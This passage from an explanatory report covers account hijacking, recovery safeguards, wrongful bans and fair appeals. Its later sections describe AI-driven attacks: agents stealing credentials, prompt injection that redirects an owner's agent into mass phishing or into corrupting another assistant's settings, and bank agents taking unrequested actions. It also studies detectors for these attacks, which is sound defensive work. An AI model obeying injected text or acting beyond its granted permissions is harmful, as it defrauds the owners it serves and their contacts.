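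A platform that moves the check outside the model also has to test it, because by Meta's account the check that failed was already outside. Before launch, and after every change to the software, an automated test should try to recover someone else's account using an unfamiliar address. The platform should also count how many reset links go to addresses that were never on the account. Meta's design was meant to keep that number at zero, so the first such link should have raised an alarm, but Meta took 44 days to discover the problem.

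A waiting period protects owners against mistakes that the tests miss. When someone asks to replace a recovery address, the platform could write to every address and number on the account in the past 90 days, wait 72 hours, and make the change only if nobody objects. The same delay should apply to any link or code sent to a new address. Otherwise a thief could reset the password without changing the recovery details, as the Instagram attackers did, according to Meta.

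If the owner asks for the change, the hijacker might object too. An objection should therefore keep the account frozen and send the case to a person, instead of automatically rejecting the request. The platform should give more weight to an objection from an address that predates the takeover than to one from an address added recently.

Waiting will annoy some genuine owners, especially businesses that lose income every day. Meta's assistant could still respond within five seconds by freezing the account and explaining what happens next. Notices also do little to protect an account like the Obama White House's if nobody reads its old email. For dormant accounts, a platform should ask for stronger proof and not treat silence as consent.

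The amount of proof should depend on what happens if the platform is wrong:

| Request | Reasonable proof | Result of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the account | A report from an old address or a known device | The owner is locked out for a short time |
| Send a reset link to a long-established address | The username | The owner gets an unwanted email |
| Replace the recovery details or turn off two-step login | Two independent proofs from before the takeover, then a waiting period | A thief gets the account |

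An owner who has just noticed a takeover may have only her old phone and a few minutes to act. The phone should be enough to freeze the account, but not to regain control of it. If she had to find her passport first, the hijacker could keep messaging her friends while she looked.

Turning off two-step login belongs in the strictest row because two-step login was the protection that worked on Instagram. If the same support chat could remove it on request, attackers would ask for that first. The two proofs also have to be independent. A code and a link sent to the same old email address count as one proof, since a thief who can read that inbox will have both.

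## What a fair appeal needs

An owner who recovers a hijacked account may find it still banned. *Appealing a terminated compromised account gets denied* (2026), a post on the developer forum of the game platform Roblox, reports that this happened to the poster's friend. A phisher took over the friend's account, traded away valuable items, uploaded models and posted illegal and abusive remarks, and Roblox deleted the account. The friend discovered the ban only after support staff restored the login details, and Roblox rejected the appeal.

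The story is second-hand and unconfirmed. If it is accurate, Roblox's support staff had already accepted that the friend owned the account and had lost control of it, but the people deciding the appeal either didn't know or didn't consider this. Another user replied that Roblox had banned them more than once because of a changed email address, although the takeover was almost four years old.

A normal appeal asks a reviewer to check again whether the content broke a rule. This corrects many mistakes. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms in the European Union overturned about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed to them. But even a reviewer who never misjudged content would reject the retired teacher's appeal, because the investment links were a scam. Her defence is that someone else posted them, which a reviewer can't tell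 from the links.

She might not be able to appeal at all. Appeals Centre Europe, which reviews disputes between users and social media platforms, advises banned users to log in and look for an option to appeal, or to check for an email explaining how. If the hijacker has changed her password and email address, she can do neither.

### Appeals that failed until a regulator wrote

Ireland's Data Protection Commission handles complaints about Meta from across the EU. Its *Record of Amicable Resolution for the Purpose of EDPB Guidelines 06/2022* (2023) describes a Facebook user who told Meta that a hacker had caused the ban. Meta replied that it had already upheld the ban on appeal. The user complained to the Commission on 14 February 2023, and the Commission wrote to Meta on 13 June. Meta then looked again and found that the account had been hijacked and that the user probably hadn't committed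 the impersonation that led to the ban. It lifted the ban and undid the hijacker's changes. The user was back in the account on 19 June, six days after the Commission's letter.

At least six other cases were similar. In one, according to the Data Protection Commission, Meta refused to lift a ban for a serious violation. After the Commission wrote to Meta, the company referred the account to a specialist team, which found that the violation had happened during the takeover. In the six cases with clear dates, owners waited between 92 and 172 days for the Commission to write to Meta, then got their accounts back within 90 days.

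The most serious accusation was over a post that Meta classed as child exploitation. Meta banned the user's Facebook and Instagram accounts in July 2022. The user denied the accusation and hired a lawyer. The Data Protection Commission doesn't mention the user claiming to have been hacked, so the user may not have known about the takeover. By May 2023, ten months later, Meta's specialists had found that the post dated from a period when someone else had access. Meta reminded the user that owners are responsible for keeping their login details secure, but returned both accounts.

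Meta therefore accepts hijacking as a defence, at least when its specialists look for it. The specialists presumably worked mostly from Meta's own records, which the company could have checked at the first appeal.

These cases can't show how often such complaints succeed, because the regulator publishes this kind of record only when the two sides settle. The route is also indirect, since the owners had complained that they couldn't access their personal data, and regaining the account solved that problem. The regulator received 16,160 new cases from individuals in 2025, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *‘Unprecedented’ caseload for data watchdog*, and many of the problems people raised about social media accounts were outside its remit.

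### The Oversight Board's first ruling on a permanent ban

The Oversight Board published its first decision on a permanent ban on 4 June 2026. Meta had banned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers in 2025 and referred five of its posts to the Board. Two showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. Meta reviewed them only after she complained to employees she knew, and it banned the account only after two rounds of complaints. The Board upheld the ban because the threats were severe, and agreed that the other three posts also broke Meta's rules.

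The issue of hijacked accounts came from the public comments, more than 750 of which met the Board's terms. Nobody in the case itself claimed to have been hijacked. Many commenters said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child sexual exploitation content. Others said strangers had taken over their accounts and caused the ban. Some reported that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. Some opened new accounts to pay for Meta's support subscription and still got no useful help, and others lost their new accounts because Meta doesn't let banned users start again. People with a grievance are the most likely to comment, so the comments don't show how common each problem is. The Board can't take such complaints as appeals under its current charter.

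The Board set out principles for Meta and other platforms. A banned user should receive detailed reasons, including what part automation played, and should still be able to read them after losing access to the account. The user should be able to explain an appeal in writing. Platforms should prioritize human review in edge cases, especially when a single violation leads to a permanent ban. The Board also said an appeal is not effective if it runs the decision through the same automated process, "expecting different results with the same inputs".

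That last principle applies to people as well as software. A human reviewer who sees only the scam links sent from the teacher's account has the same information as the filter that caught them, and will reach the same result.

The Board suggested that appeal forms could offer tags for common exceptions, such as "it's news reporting" and "it's satire". Both examples are about the content, so neither fits an owner who agrees that the post broke the rules but didn't write it. Similarly, the Board's proposals for public reporting would count bans by rule and by type of penalty, but not the bans that a platform reversed because of a hijacking.

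These are guiding principles, not formal recommendations. The Board treated the case as a pilot and expects to make recommendations in later account cases. SMEX (2026), a Lebanese digital rights organisation, still calls them recommendations. It also wants Meta to stop reviewers from deciding appeals against their own decisions, as the Board had recommended in an earlier case. Using a second reviewer would be fairer, but it would help a hijacked owner only if that reviewer also saw the login records.

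Meta welcomed the decision, pointed out that the Board had upheld its ban, and promised "initial responses" after a review, according to MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*. That statement doesn't commit Meta to any change for owners of hijacked accounts.

### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act gives banned users firmer rights. It covers online services offered to people in the EU, wherever the company is based. Four articles in the text published by the Council of the European Union (2022) matter to owners of hijacked accounts, though the text doesn't treat hijacking as a separate case.

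Article 17 requires a platform to give clear and specific reasons when it suspends or closes an account over content. These must include the facts it relied on, any use of automation and the ways to challenge the decision. But the duty applies only if the platform knows the user's electronic contact details, and after a takeover the address on file may be the hijacker's. The article also exempts "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which describes much of what hijackers post. A platform could rely on that exemption to give the teacher no reasons.

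Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge, from the day it informs them of its decision. The platform must reverse the decision if the complaint shows that the content was allowed, or contains information indicating that "the complainant's conduct does not warrant the measure taken". The second ground suits the owner of a hijacked account, who can admit that the links were a scam and still argue that nothing she did warranted a ban. That is the natural reading, but a platform could contest it.

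Article 20 also requires qualified staff to supervise these decisions and bars platforms from making them by automation alone. The wording still allows software to do most of the review and a person to approve the result.

Facebook and Instagram may not meet even the basic requirements for a fair appeal. In October 2025 the European Commission found that their appeals did not appear to let users give explanations or supporting evidence, RTÉ reported. If so, the owner of a hijacked account could not tell the reviewer about the takeover. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta breach their transparency obligations* describes this as a preliminary finding, which is not a final ruling.

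Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The platform must cooperate in good faith and pay the fees if the user wins, but it doesn't have to follow the decision. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in a very complex case.

Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to suspend users who frequently provide "manifestly illegal content", after a warning and for a reasonable period. Platforms must first consider how much of this content there was, what share of the user's posts it made up, how serious it was and, where they can identify it, what the user intended. The owner of a hijacked account did not intend what the hijacker posted. But the article doesn't cover bans based only on a platform's own rules, so it doesn't directly protect owners from many bans.

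Small companies are exempt from Articles 20, 21 and 23 unless their platforms are very large. The owner of a hijacked account on a small forum may therefore have a right to reasons but no right under the Act to an appeal.

### What outside dispute bodies have decided

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), the largest published set of figures on disputed bans, doesn't show how owners of hijacked accounts fare, because the centre doesn't accept cases about hacked accounts. The centre also excludes cases about impersonation and child sexual abuse material, so it would have turned away some of the Irish complainants even if they had never mentioned a hacker.

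Owners whose cases the centre accepts rarely get a real review. By March 2026 it had received more than 14,000 requests about account suspensions, and more than 5,000 were within its scope. It had reviewed the content and reached a decision in fewer than 150. It disagreed with the platform in 35% of those, but there were too few cases to conclude much about bans in general. Meta supplied the relevant content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline.

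When a platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre can decide for the user by default. It issued 7,378 such decisions in a year, mostly about suspended accounts. A default decision doesn't oblige the platform to restore anything, and the centre doesn't always find out whether platforms have done so. Its decisions, default or otherwise, took 65 days on average.

Owners of hijacked accounts would need more than better cooperation from platforms. In a suspension case, Appeals Centre Europe asks for the last piece of content that supposedly broke the rules. For the teacher, that would be a scam link, and the centre would have to agree with the ban. To judge her defence, it would need the login records and someone who could interpret them.

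The European Commission explains that users can choose any certified body that handles their type of dispute. If one body doesn't accept hijacking cases, the owner of a hijacked account should check whether another does. Users can also go to court at any stage, according to *How can I dispute a platform decision?*, a guide from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.

### Owners outside the European Union

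Elsewhere, owners depend much more on the platform's own procedure and on outside pressure. Woodrow (2025), in *More Facebook, Instagram accounts falsely linked to predatory behavior restored*, describes how a San Francisco television station sent Meta 70 banned accounts to review. Within a few days, viewers were writing to thank the station for getting their accounts back. These were mistaken bans, not hijackings, but they show that a review can be quick when somebody Meta listens to asks for it.

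An Australian business can ask the small business ombudsman for help, and Emília Bizzotto, the Brazilian journalist, went to court. Any owner can improve the odds of a successful appeal by reporting the takeover as early as possible and keeping the reference number. The appeal should state when the owner last had access, when they noticed the problem and, above all, whether support staff have already returned the account to them. It should not argue that the posts were harmless if they weren't.

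### A workable appeal procedure

A platform could fix most of these problems with the records it already has:

1. **A hijacking ground.** The appeal form offers the option "someone else used my account" and works for people who can't log in. It asks for dates and any earlier report. The platform checks separately that the person appealing owns the account.
2. **Automatic retrieval of records.** Software collects the logins, devices, sessions, connected applications and changes to recovery details, along with anything support staff have already found. It does this for every appeal against a permanent ban, because some owners don't know that they were hijacked.
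3. **A reviewer who can see the takeover window.** The reviewer gets a timeline that shows which session or application produced each violation. This person did not make the original decision and has the power to reverse it.
4. **A stated standard of proof.** The platform publishes how sure it has to be that the owner was responsible before it keeps a ban.
5. **A deadline.** The platform decides within 14 days.
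6. **No deletion in the meantime.** The account and its records stay intact until the appeal and any outside dispute are over.
7. **Full repair.** If the owner wins, the platform cancels the hijacker's strikes, restores linked accounts and corrects the reason recorded for the ban.

In the Roblox case, the second step alone might have been enough, since the appeal reviewer would have seen that support staff had just restored the owner's login details.

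The standard of proof should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Under the 90% threshold from the earlier example, the owner of the account with a new device would win her appeal, because the chance that she was guilty was only 47%.

For the most harmful violations, a missed offender counted as a loss of 81 units, and the threshold was a 10% probability of guilt. An owner whose account also had a changed recovery address would narrowly lose her appeal, because the two signs together left a 15% chance that she was guilty. She would win with one more piece of evidence, such as an early report. If hijacked owners with these two signs are three times as likely as guilty ones to make such a report, it lowers the probability of guilt to about 6%.

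The platform could also return the account with temporary limits, such as no messages to strangers. If the limits cut the harm a guilty owner could do from 81 to 9, the threshold becomes 9/(9 + 9), or 50%, so the owner with a 15% chance of guilt gets her account back. The Oversight Board criticised Meta for having no option in serious cases between a permanent ban and the ordinary strike system. For a possible victim, though, the limits should be a precaution and carry no strike.

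Article 20 of the law requires platforms to be "timely" in handling internal appeals but sets no fixed deadline. A 14-day deadline would fit the earlier estimate that an 18-day freeze harms an innocent owner as much as a ban. Missing the deadline also needs a consequence, or the platform can ignore it as easily as it can ignore a default decision. For ordinary violations, the platform could be required to return the account with temporary limits. For the most serious ones, a senior reviewer could be required to explain the delay and set a new date.

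An Irish case shows why deletion has to wait until an appeal is decided. The Data Protection Commission records that a hijacker's activity on a Facebook account led Meta to ban both that account and the owner's Instagram account. The owner complained in May 2022 and eventually got the Facebook account back. But Meta had already deleted the Instagram account under its standard rules because the suspension had lasted so long. Nobody could restore it, even though Meta now accepted that there had been a hijacking.

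A platform should list everything that the original ban affected and check each item. The Data Protection Commission describes a case in which a violation on a hijacked Facebook account also led to the loss of the owner's Instagram account, and Meta restored both. In another case, a hijacking led to the loss of a personal account and a business page. The Commission recorded that the owner had regained the personal account but didn't mention what happened to the page. The platform should also keep the corrected record with the account, so that an old takeover doesn't trigger a new ban years later.

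### Cost, false claims and disclosure

Reading login records takes longer than glancing at a post. Suppose, for illustration, that a platform receives 10,000 appeals against permanent bans each day, and its software finds a specific sign of a takeover in 2,000 of them. At ten minutes each, reviewing those 2,000 would take about 333 hours, or about 48 people working seven hours each. A company with billions of users could afford that, and a small platform would have far fewer cases.

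The other 8,000 would get an ordinary review of the content. These would include some real victims, such as people whose hijacker worked through malware on their own computer. They need a chance to send outside evidence, and the platform should have specialists check a random sample of these cases to estimate how many victims it misses.

Many guilty owners will tick the hijacking box once the form offers one, but the procedure still works because the decision depends on the records. A well-written story shouldn't count for much either. The Law Society of Ireland reports that the Irish regulator found many people had used AI to prepare their complaints, which made the paperwork longer and more complex.

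A guilty owner could still stage a takeover before breaking the rules. The platform can make that hard to repeat by requiring two-step login after the first successful appeal and stronger evidence for the next one. Article 23 also requires platforms, after a warning, to suspend the handling of complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. That rule is appropriate for people who lie repeatedly, but a platform shouldn't use it against an owner who appeals twice because nobody read the login records the first time.

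Detailed reasons can help attackers. A hijacker who learns that he was caught because he used a new device will try to imitate the owner's device next time. In the Irish child exploitation case, Meta did not disclose the content, the specific reasons for the ban, or how it had flagged and reviewed the post. The Data Protection Commission accepted this, noting that a third party had posted the content after breaking into the accounts.

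The platform can protect its methods and still tell an owner enough to contest the decision. It could give her the rule at issue, the time of the violation, the type of device and the approximate location of the login, but not the weight of each signal or the threshold for an alarm. She could then reply that she was at work in another city, or recognise her nephew's tablet. The platform should confirm her identity first, because a hijacker would learn from the same details where she lives and what phone she uses. An outside dispute body could see the full record in confidence.

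### Where AI review helps and where it repeats the error

AI is well suited to assembling the evidence. It can sort hundreds of logins by time, match each post to a session, read an owner's explanation in any language and search for the same scam on unrelated accounts. It could do this in seconds, so a human reviewer could start with the timeline instead of the scam link.

An AI agent can also choose which cases a person should read. In Meta's test on 397 difficult advertising accounts, the agent flagged 184 as hijacked and was wrong about three out of four of them, so such an agent shouldn't decide appeals alone. But the flagged accounts included 46 of the 50 victims, so people with more time and better evidence could have reviewed nearly all the victims' cases by reading less than half of the files.

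An AI reviewing an appeal will repeat the first error if it receives only the content again. A newer or larger model doesn't solve this, because it will detect the scam link even more reliably. Training a model on past appeals can also teach it the same error, just as training on past suspensions does.

Meta says that people still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. That protects the owner of a hijacked account only if the reviewer sees more than the post and the AI's recommendation. A platform can test its whole appeal procedure, including human review, by running it on banned accounts where support staff have already confirmed a takeover and the violation came from the hijacker's device. The share of those bans that the platform upholds measures how often the appeal fails owners whose accounts were hijacked.

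## What changes when agents take over accounts or run them

Login records can often separate a hijacker from an owner because the two use different devices, are active at different hours and do different things. AI agents, which are programs that log in, post or buy on someone's behalf, make those records harder to interpret. Attackers can use agents to take over accounts in bulk. Owners can also let their own agents run their accounts, and strangers can write text that causes those agents to act against the owners' interests.

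### What attackers have done so far

Microsoft reported a large phishing campaign on 6 April 2026, according to *AI-Enabled Device Code Phishing Campaign* (2026), an advisory from IMDA, Singapore's communications regulator. The attackers abused a login method designed for devices on which typing a password is awkward, such as televisions. The television shows a short code, and the user approves the login by entering the code on a phone or computer. The attackers started the login themselves and tricked account owners into approving it, using generative AI to write emails that suited each person's job.

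According to Paubox's *AI phishing campaign compromises hundreds of Microsoft organizations*, the attackers launched 10 to 15 separate campaigns a day from 15 March, and a Microsoft vice-president said there were hundreds of compromises a day. AI wrote the emails, but the later steps Microsoft describes look more like the work of conventional scripts than of an agent making decisions.

SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that an intruder broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up several AI agents there. The agents collected thousands of credentials, such as passwords and access keys, in under six hours, and fixed their own technical problems. The number of accounts later misused may be much lower than the number of credentials stolen.

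Google also said that it had not seen fully autonomous attacks on real targets. But the security company Flashpoint claims, as reported in TechRadar's *In 2026 cybercrime has reached a point of total convergence*, that agents now do everything from phishing to password testing "without any human control". Google's statement fits the known cases better. In Google's own example, a person broke in first and then instructed the agents.

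People using AI agents can still do a lot of damage. *Man Hires Swarm of AI Agents to Go on Epic Hacking Spree* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes one criminal who used agents to attack more than 100 companies. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that hackers are becoming "AI agent babysitters", which suggests that they still watch over the work. In November, India's cybersecurity agency warned of AI-assisted attacks that abuse trusted business procedures to trigger unauthorised payments (The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026).

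Most takeovers probably still depend on familiar weaknesses. IBM's *X-Force Threat Intelligence Index 2026* (2026) finds that attackers succeed mainly through poor control of logins and access, and the security company Sophos (2026) concludes that AI is speeding up attacks without creating new types. The FBI's August warning about social media accounts also described ordinary methods.

Nobody has a reliable count of takeovers by agents. The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related only if the victim mentions AI, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*, and many victims can't know whether AI was involved. Security vendors publish much larger numbers. Arkose Labs' *Stop the $15.6B ATO Crisis Before It Destroys Your Platform* attributes a surge in takeovers partly to agents. Its $15.6 billion figure is about 43 times the $359.7 million in takeover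 losses that Americans reported to the FBI for 2025. Unreported losses could explain some of the gap, but the company sells protection against takeovers, and its figure isn't a count of attacks by agents.

### A login that the owner approved

Suppose an accountant at a furniture maker opens what looks like a supplier's invoice, and the page asks her to confirm her identity with a code. She enters the code on Microsoft's genuine site, gives her password and completes two-step login, which lets the attacker into her account. That evening the company's customers receive emails with new bank details for their payments.

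Two-step login stopped the attackers who abused Instagram's recovery tool, but it doesn't help here because the accountant completes it for the attacker. A reviewer can correctly conclude from the completed check that she was present, but she didn't send the emails.

The events around the login are more informative. Microsoft's tools check for this kind of login soon after someone clicks a link from an unusual sender, and for later activity from servers that attackers are known to use. In some cases the attackers registered a new device within ten minutes to keep their access. In others they waited several hours, then created mail rules that redirected or hid messages.

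The campaign also shows that ending all sessions may not lock an attacker out immediately. Microsoft says the attacker's existing access often keeps working for up to an hour, so it recommends temporarily disabling the account, even though this may briefly disrupt the business. An agent that sends one message a second could send 3,600 in that hour. A platform with the same weakness should freeze posting and payments first.

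### Why imitation has become cheaper

COMPA, the early detector of hijacked accounts, relied on imitation being expensive. It also flagged ordinary accounts only in groups that sent similar messages.

A language model can write a different message for each of 1,000 accounts. If the links also differ, COMPA finds no group and flags none of the accounts, however strange each message is. The same Microsoft vice-president said that the email campaign's "highly varied and unique payloads" made it harder to detect by looking for patterns.

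Malware can also act through the owner's real device instead of imitating it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes PROMPTSPY, malicious Android software that sends a description of the phone's screen to one of Google's Gemini models and receives instructions on where to tap. It can also record and replay the owner's PIN or unlock pattern. Google disabled the attackers' resources and found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in its store.

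If such software posted from the retired teacher's own phone, the application, device and connection would all look normal. In the earlier example, using her usual app cut the scam post's COMPA score from 5.9 to 2.6. Also posting in her usual afternoon hours would cut it to about 1.75.

Hijackers find it harder to vary their aims, because they still have to keep their access, hide replies from the owner and collect money somewhere. A platform can look for those actions in sequence, and for bank accounts or wallets that appear in scams on several unrelated accounts. Shared internet addresses are less reliable evidence. In Google's case, the agents' traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim organisation's own addresses.

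### When the owner lets an agent run the account

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported in October that major American banks were detecting unauthorised AI agents inside customers' accounts. Some appeared to attempt actions their users hadn't requested. JPMorgan, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley were among the banks trying to contain the risk. CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) calls them personal agents, which suggests that customers had let them in. An account isn't hijacked just because its owner chose to use an agent the bank hasn't approved.

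An agent's activity can look like a hijacker's. Suppose the teacher asks an agent to welcome new members of her gardening club, and it uses the website at two in the morning to send one of them a link to a plant nursery. The application, recipient, link and hour are all unusual for her, so COMPA would give this message a score of 5.9, the same as the scam.

Agents weaken the evidence in an investigation too. In the earlier example of 1,000 accounts flagged for scam links, a new device raised the probability of hijacking from 10% to 53%. Now suppose that 300 of the 900 guilty owners post through agents, each of which appears as a new device:

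| Accounts with a new device | Hijacked | Owner responsible | Probability of hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No owner uses an agent | 80 | 72 | 53% |
| 300 guilty owners use agents | 80 | 348 | 19% |

A new device used to be 10 times as likely to appear on a hijacked account as on one that wasn't hijacked, and is now only about twice as likely. A platform that kept using the old ratio would believe far too many guilty owners who claimed they had been hijacked.

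### How an agent can identify itself

The platform needs to know which program is acting and what the owner has allowed it to do. The agent's provider can prove which program is acting by having the agent digitally sign each request with a secret key. The platform checks the signature with a matching key that the provider publishes. HTTP Message Signatures, a 2024 internet standard, defines a way to sign web requests like this. But a valid signature doesn't show that the owner sent the agent, because a hijacker can use the same provider's agent.

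Permission needs a separate mechanism. OAuth, a widely used standard for connecting outside applications to an account, works in four steps:

1. The agent sends the owner to the platform's own site, where she logs in.
2. The site shows her what the agent is asking to do, and she approves or refuses.
3. The platform gives the agent a token, a string of characters that it presents with each later request.
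4. The platform checks that the token is still valid and covers the requested action.

A bank could issue a token that lets an agent pay existing payees up to $200 a day but not add new ones. This would help the bank's enforcement as well as the customer:

| | Agent uses the owner's password | Agent has its own token |
|---|---|---|
| What the log shows | A login by the owner | An action by the agent |
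| Powers | Everything the owner can do | Only what she approved |
| How to stop it | Change the password and end every session | Cancel the token |
| Behavioural profile | Mixed with the owner's | Separate |

A sudden change in behaviour regains much of its value as evidence of hijacking when the agent has its own profile. If an agent has answered 30 enquiries a day for two months and then messages 340 people, it has departed from its own habits, even if it has always worked at night.

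Tokens also create risks. Sophos describes how attackers used tokens from Salesloft's chatbot Drift to access companies' Salesforce systems. The email campaign Microsoft described also abused a form of OAuth, so an owner who approves a request on a genuine site may have been tricked into it. The approval page should name the program and show where the request came from. Microsoft's login already asks users to confirm that they are signing in to the application they expect.

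The banks' discoveries suggest that adoption of bank-issued tokens is still patchy. If every customer's agent had used one, the banks would have known about the agents and could have limited them. A bank that wants customers to stop giving agents their passwords has to offer a practical alternative, because a ban alone mostly encourages customers to hide their agents.

### When hostile text redirects the agent

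A baker lets an agent answer customers' messages through a properly limited token. The agent treats text in one message as an instruction and sends all 200 of her customers a link to a fake payment page. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

The platform finds no unknown device, changed recovery address or stolen password. The agent has run from the same servers for months, and the baker did give it permission to send messages. But someone else has used her account without her permission, so it still makes sense to treat it as hijacked, even though the hijacker never logged in.

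The takeover window is also different. It opens when the agent reads the hostile text and closes when that text can no longer influence the agent. Resetting the baker's password does not close it. Restarting the agent may not be enough either, according to *ChainWatch* (Narayan, Jyoti and Singh, 2026). The paper cites a case in which hostile text made one coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, write a malicious entry into the settings of another, Claude Code, which loaded it the next time it started. The platform should cancel the agent's token and withhold a new one until the agent's provider has checked its memory, settings and connected tools.

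Several organisations hold parts of the evidence:

| Record | Likely holder | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's instructions | Agent provider | Whether the baker asked for the messages |
| Text that the agent read, with its source and time | Agent provider | Hostile text shortly before the messages |
| Each use of a tool and its result | Agent provider or the tool's operator | The order of the agent's actions |
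| Past versions of each tool's description | The tool's operator | A change after the owner approved the tool |
| Messages and the token behind them | Platform | That the agent sent them, and not the baker |

Some of these records may not exist. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024. Narayan and colleagues point out that MCP doesn't require anyone to log how an agent uses its tools. The operator of a tool can also change its description after the user has approved it, and the agent's software has no built-in way to detect the change. A platform that accepts agents could require their providers to log tool use.

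### Detecting redirection from a sequence of actions

Each step that a redirected agent takes can look harmless, so checking each action separately isn't enough. Narayan and colleagues cite earlier research in which attacks made of such steps succeeded more than 90% of the time against GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, with no defences in place. The rate for newer models may differ.

The proposed system, ChainWatch, would sit between the agent and its tools and examine the whole session. It would convert each action into 20 numbers that describe, for example, whether the action reads or sends data, how sensitive the data is and whether a tool's output contains instructions. It would then assign the action to one of six stages of an attack: reconnaissance, trust building, injection, escalation, spread to other systems and removal of data.

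To choose the stage, ChainWatch would use a hidden Markov model, which infers something unobserved (the stage) from something observed (the action). The model combines the probability of moving from one stage to the next with the probability of seeing the action at that stage. Suppose an agent has just been in reconnaissance and now adds a payee at a bank. With invented probabilities, the calculation would be:

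| Possible stage | Chance of moving there | Chance of this action there | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust building | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Escalation | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.040 |

Escalation is the better explanation, although moving to it is less common. Five rules would then look for suspicious patterns in the last ten actions. Two would block the pending action, for example, when an agent reads sensitive data and soon afterwards tries to send it elsewhere. The other three would warn a person.

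Narayan and colleagues have not built ChainWatch. They chose its settings by judgement and traced five known types of attack through the design on paper, because they found no suitable labelled sessions to test it on. In one example, a redirected agent checks a bank balance, lists the payees, adds a new one and tries to transfer money, and ChainWatch blocks the transfer. An agent would take the same four steps if a customer asked it to pay a new plumber, so the design may also block legitimate payments. In another example, an agent starts redirecting someone's WhatsApp messages, and the paper reports a critical alert although only a warning rule applies.

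Other systems have been through tests, but none of those tests shows that they can catch an agent redirected over several steps:

| System | What it examines | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| MCPShield | Changes in how a tool provider's server behaves | Tested, but without multi-step attacks |
| MCP-Guard | Each action separately | Tested, but without multi-step attacks |
| MindGuard | Whether a tool's hostile description influenced an action | Tested, but without multi-step attacks |
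| ChainWatch | The sequence of actions in a session | Designed only |
| Walusimbi and Ssentongo's bank system | Each account's recent events | Tested on synthetic data, without redirected agents |

The last of these comes from *An Autonomous AI Security Agent for Banking* (Walusimbi and Ssentongo, 2026), and its results show how hard the task may be. The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attacks caught, and a perfect detector scores 1. The system scored 0.169 on account takeovers in the transaction data and only 0.064 on payments that criminals had redirected, where the amount was normal and only the recipient was new. A redirected agent could make this kind of payment.

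Their system's response to uncertainty is more useful here. At medium risk, it asks for another proof of identity and places a hold that the customer can lift herself. For an account with an agent, that request has to reach the owner through a channel the agent can't use. An agent that can read the baker's email can also enter a code sent there.

### Who answers for a redirected agent

Under strict responsibility, the baker would be responsible for everything her agent did. If owners are responsible only for what they did themselves, she would be cleared unless she had asked for the messages. Carelessness is easier to judge here than with a password, because the token records what she allowed. If the agent only needed to reply to enquiries and she let it message every customer, she took an avoidable risk. That may justify giving the agent a token with fewer permissions in future, but not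 banning her for fraud.

American payment law is stricter when a customer has shared access to her account. Under Regulation E, if she gives someone the means to use it, that person's transfers generally count as authorised until she tells the bank that the person is no longer authorised. The rule was written with people in mind, and it is less clear how it applies to an AI agent.

The agent's provider can do the most to prevent others from redirecting it. The provider can train the agent to ignore instructions in customers' messages, ask the owner before any mass mailing and keep a full log. Because the provider has a reason to blame the baker or the platform, it should have to give her the log of the incident. The platform can limit how many people a new agent may contact in a day. The platform should be held responsible for the harm if it offered no such limit and then banned the owner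 for what the agent did.

Sometimes an agent makes a mistake without anyone redirecting it, as the agents at the American banks may have done. The platform should record these cases separately, because searching for a hijacker would be pointless. Its list of reason codes needs two more entries, "owner's agent, redirected" and "owner's agent, error".

"My agent did it" will become a common excuse. The provider's log can disprove it if it records the owner asking for the scam. Finding hostile text that redirected the agent doesn't prove the owner innocent, because she could have had a friend send it. Her claim is much stronger if the same text also redirected the agents of owners with no connection to her.

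### When an AI provider bans the victim

AI companies also ban customers who break their rules, so a thief who misuses a stolen account can get its owner banned. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts. The study included only banned accounts with enough detail to analyse, so it doesn't show how many customers Anthropic banned in total.

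The analysis treats each account as one "actor". This is convenient for studying attack methods, but it would count an innocent customer's stolen account as the attacker's, much as the 2014 Twitter study counted suspended victims as fraudsters. Anthropic also gives each account a risk score by adding the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm and the actual or potential impact. Because it adds these instead of multiplying them, an account can score highly without any sign of bad intent. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that they would notice a novice who accidentally made a dangerous tool. The score is useful for deciding what to investigate, but it can't establish that the customer is guilty.

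AI accounts are valuable to thieves. Sophos reports that criminals now collect logins and tokens connected to companies' AI services. FIR Risk's *INTEL-11* gives a second-hand figure, attributed to IBM, of over 300,000 ChatGPT logins for sale. SiliconANGLE describes a related theft in April 2026, in which an attacker used an exposed access token to rent powerful processors at the victim's expense.

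Some suspicious AI accounts are fraudulent rather than stolen, so they have no innocent owner whom enforcement could harm. For example, Google Threat Intelligence Group found criminals registering accounts automatically and moving from one to the next to exploit free trials.

Suppose a translation company uses an API key, a secret string that lets its software send requests to an AI model. A developer accidentally publishes the key. The company normally sends 2,000 translation requests on a working day, but one Saturday night a thief uses the key to send 80,000 requests for help with malware. If the provider bans the company, all the company's customers lose the translation service.

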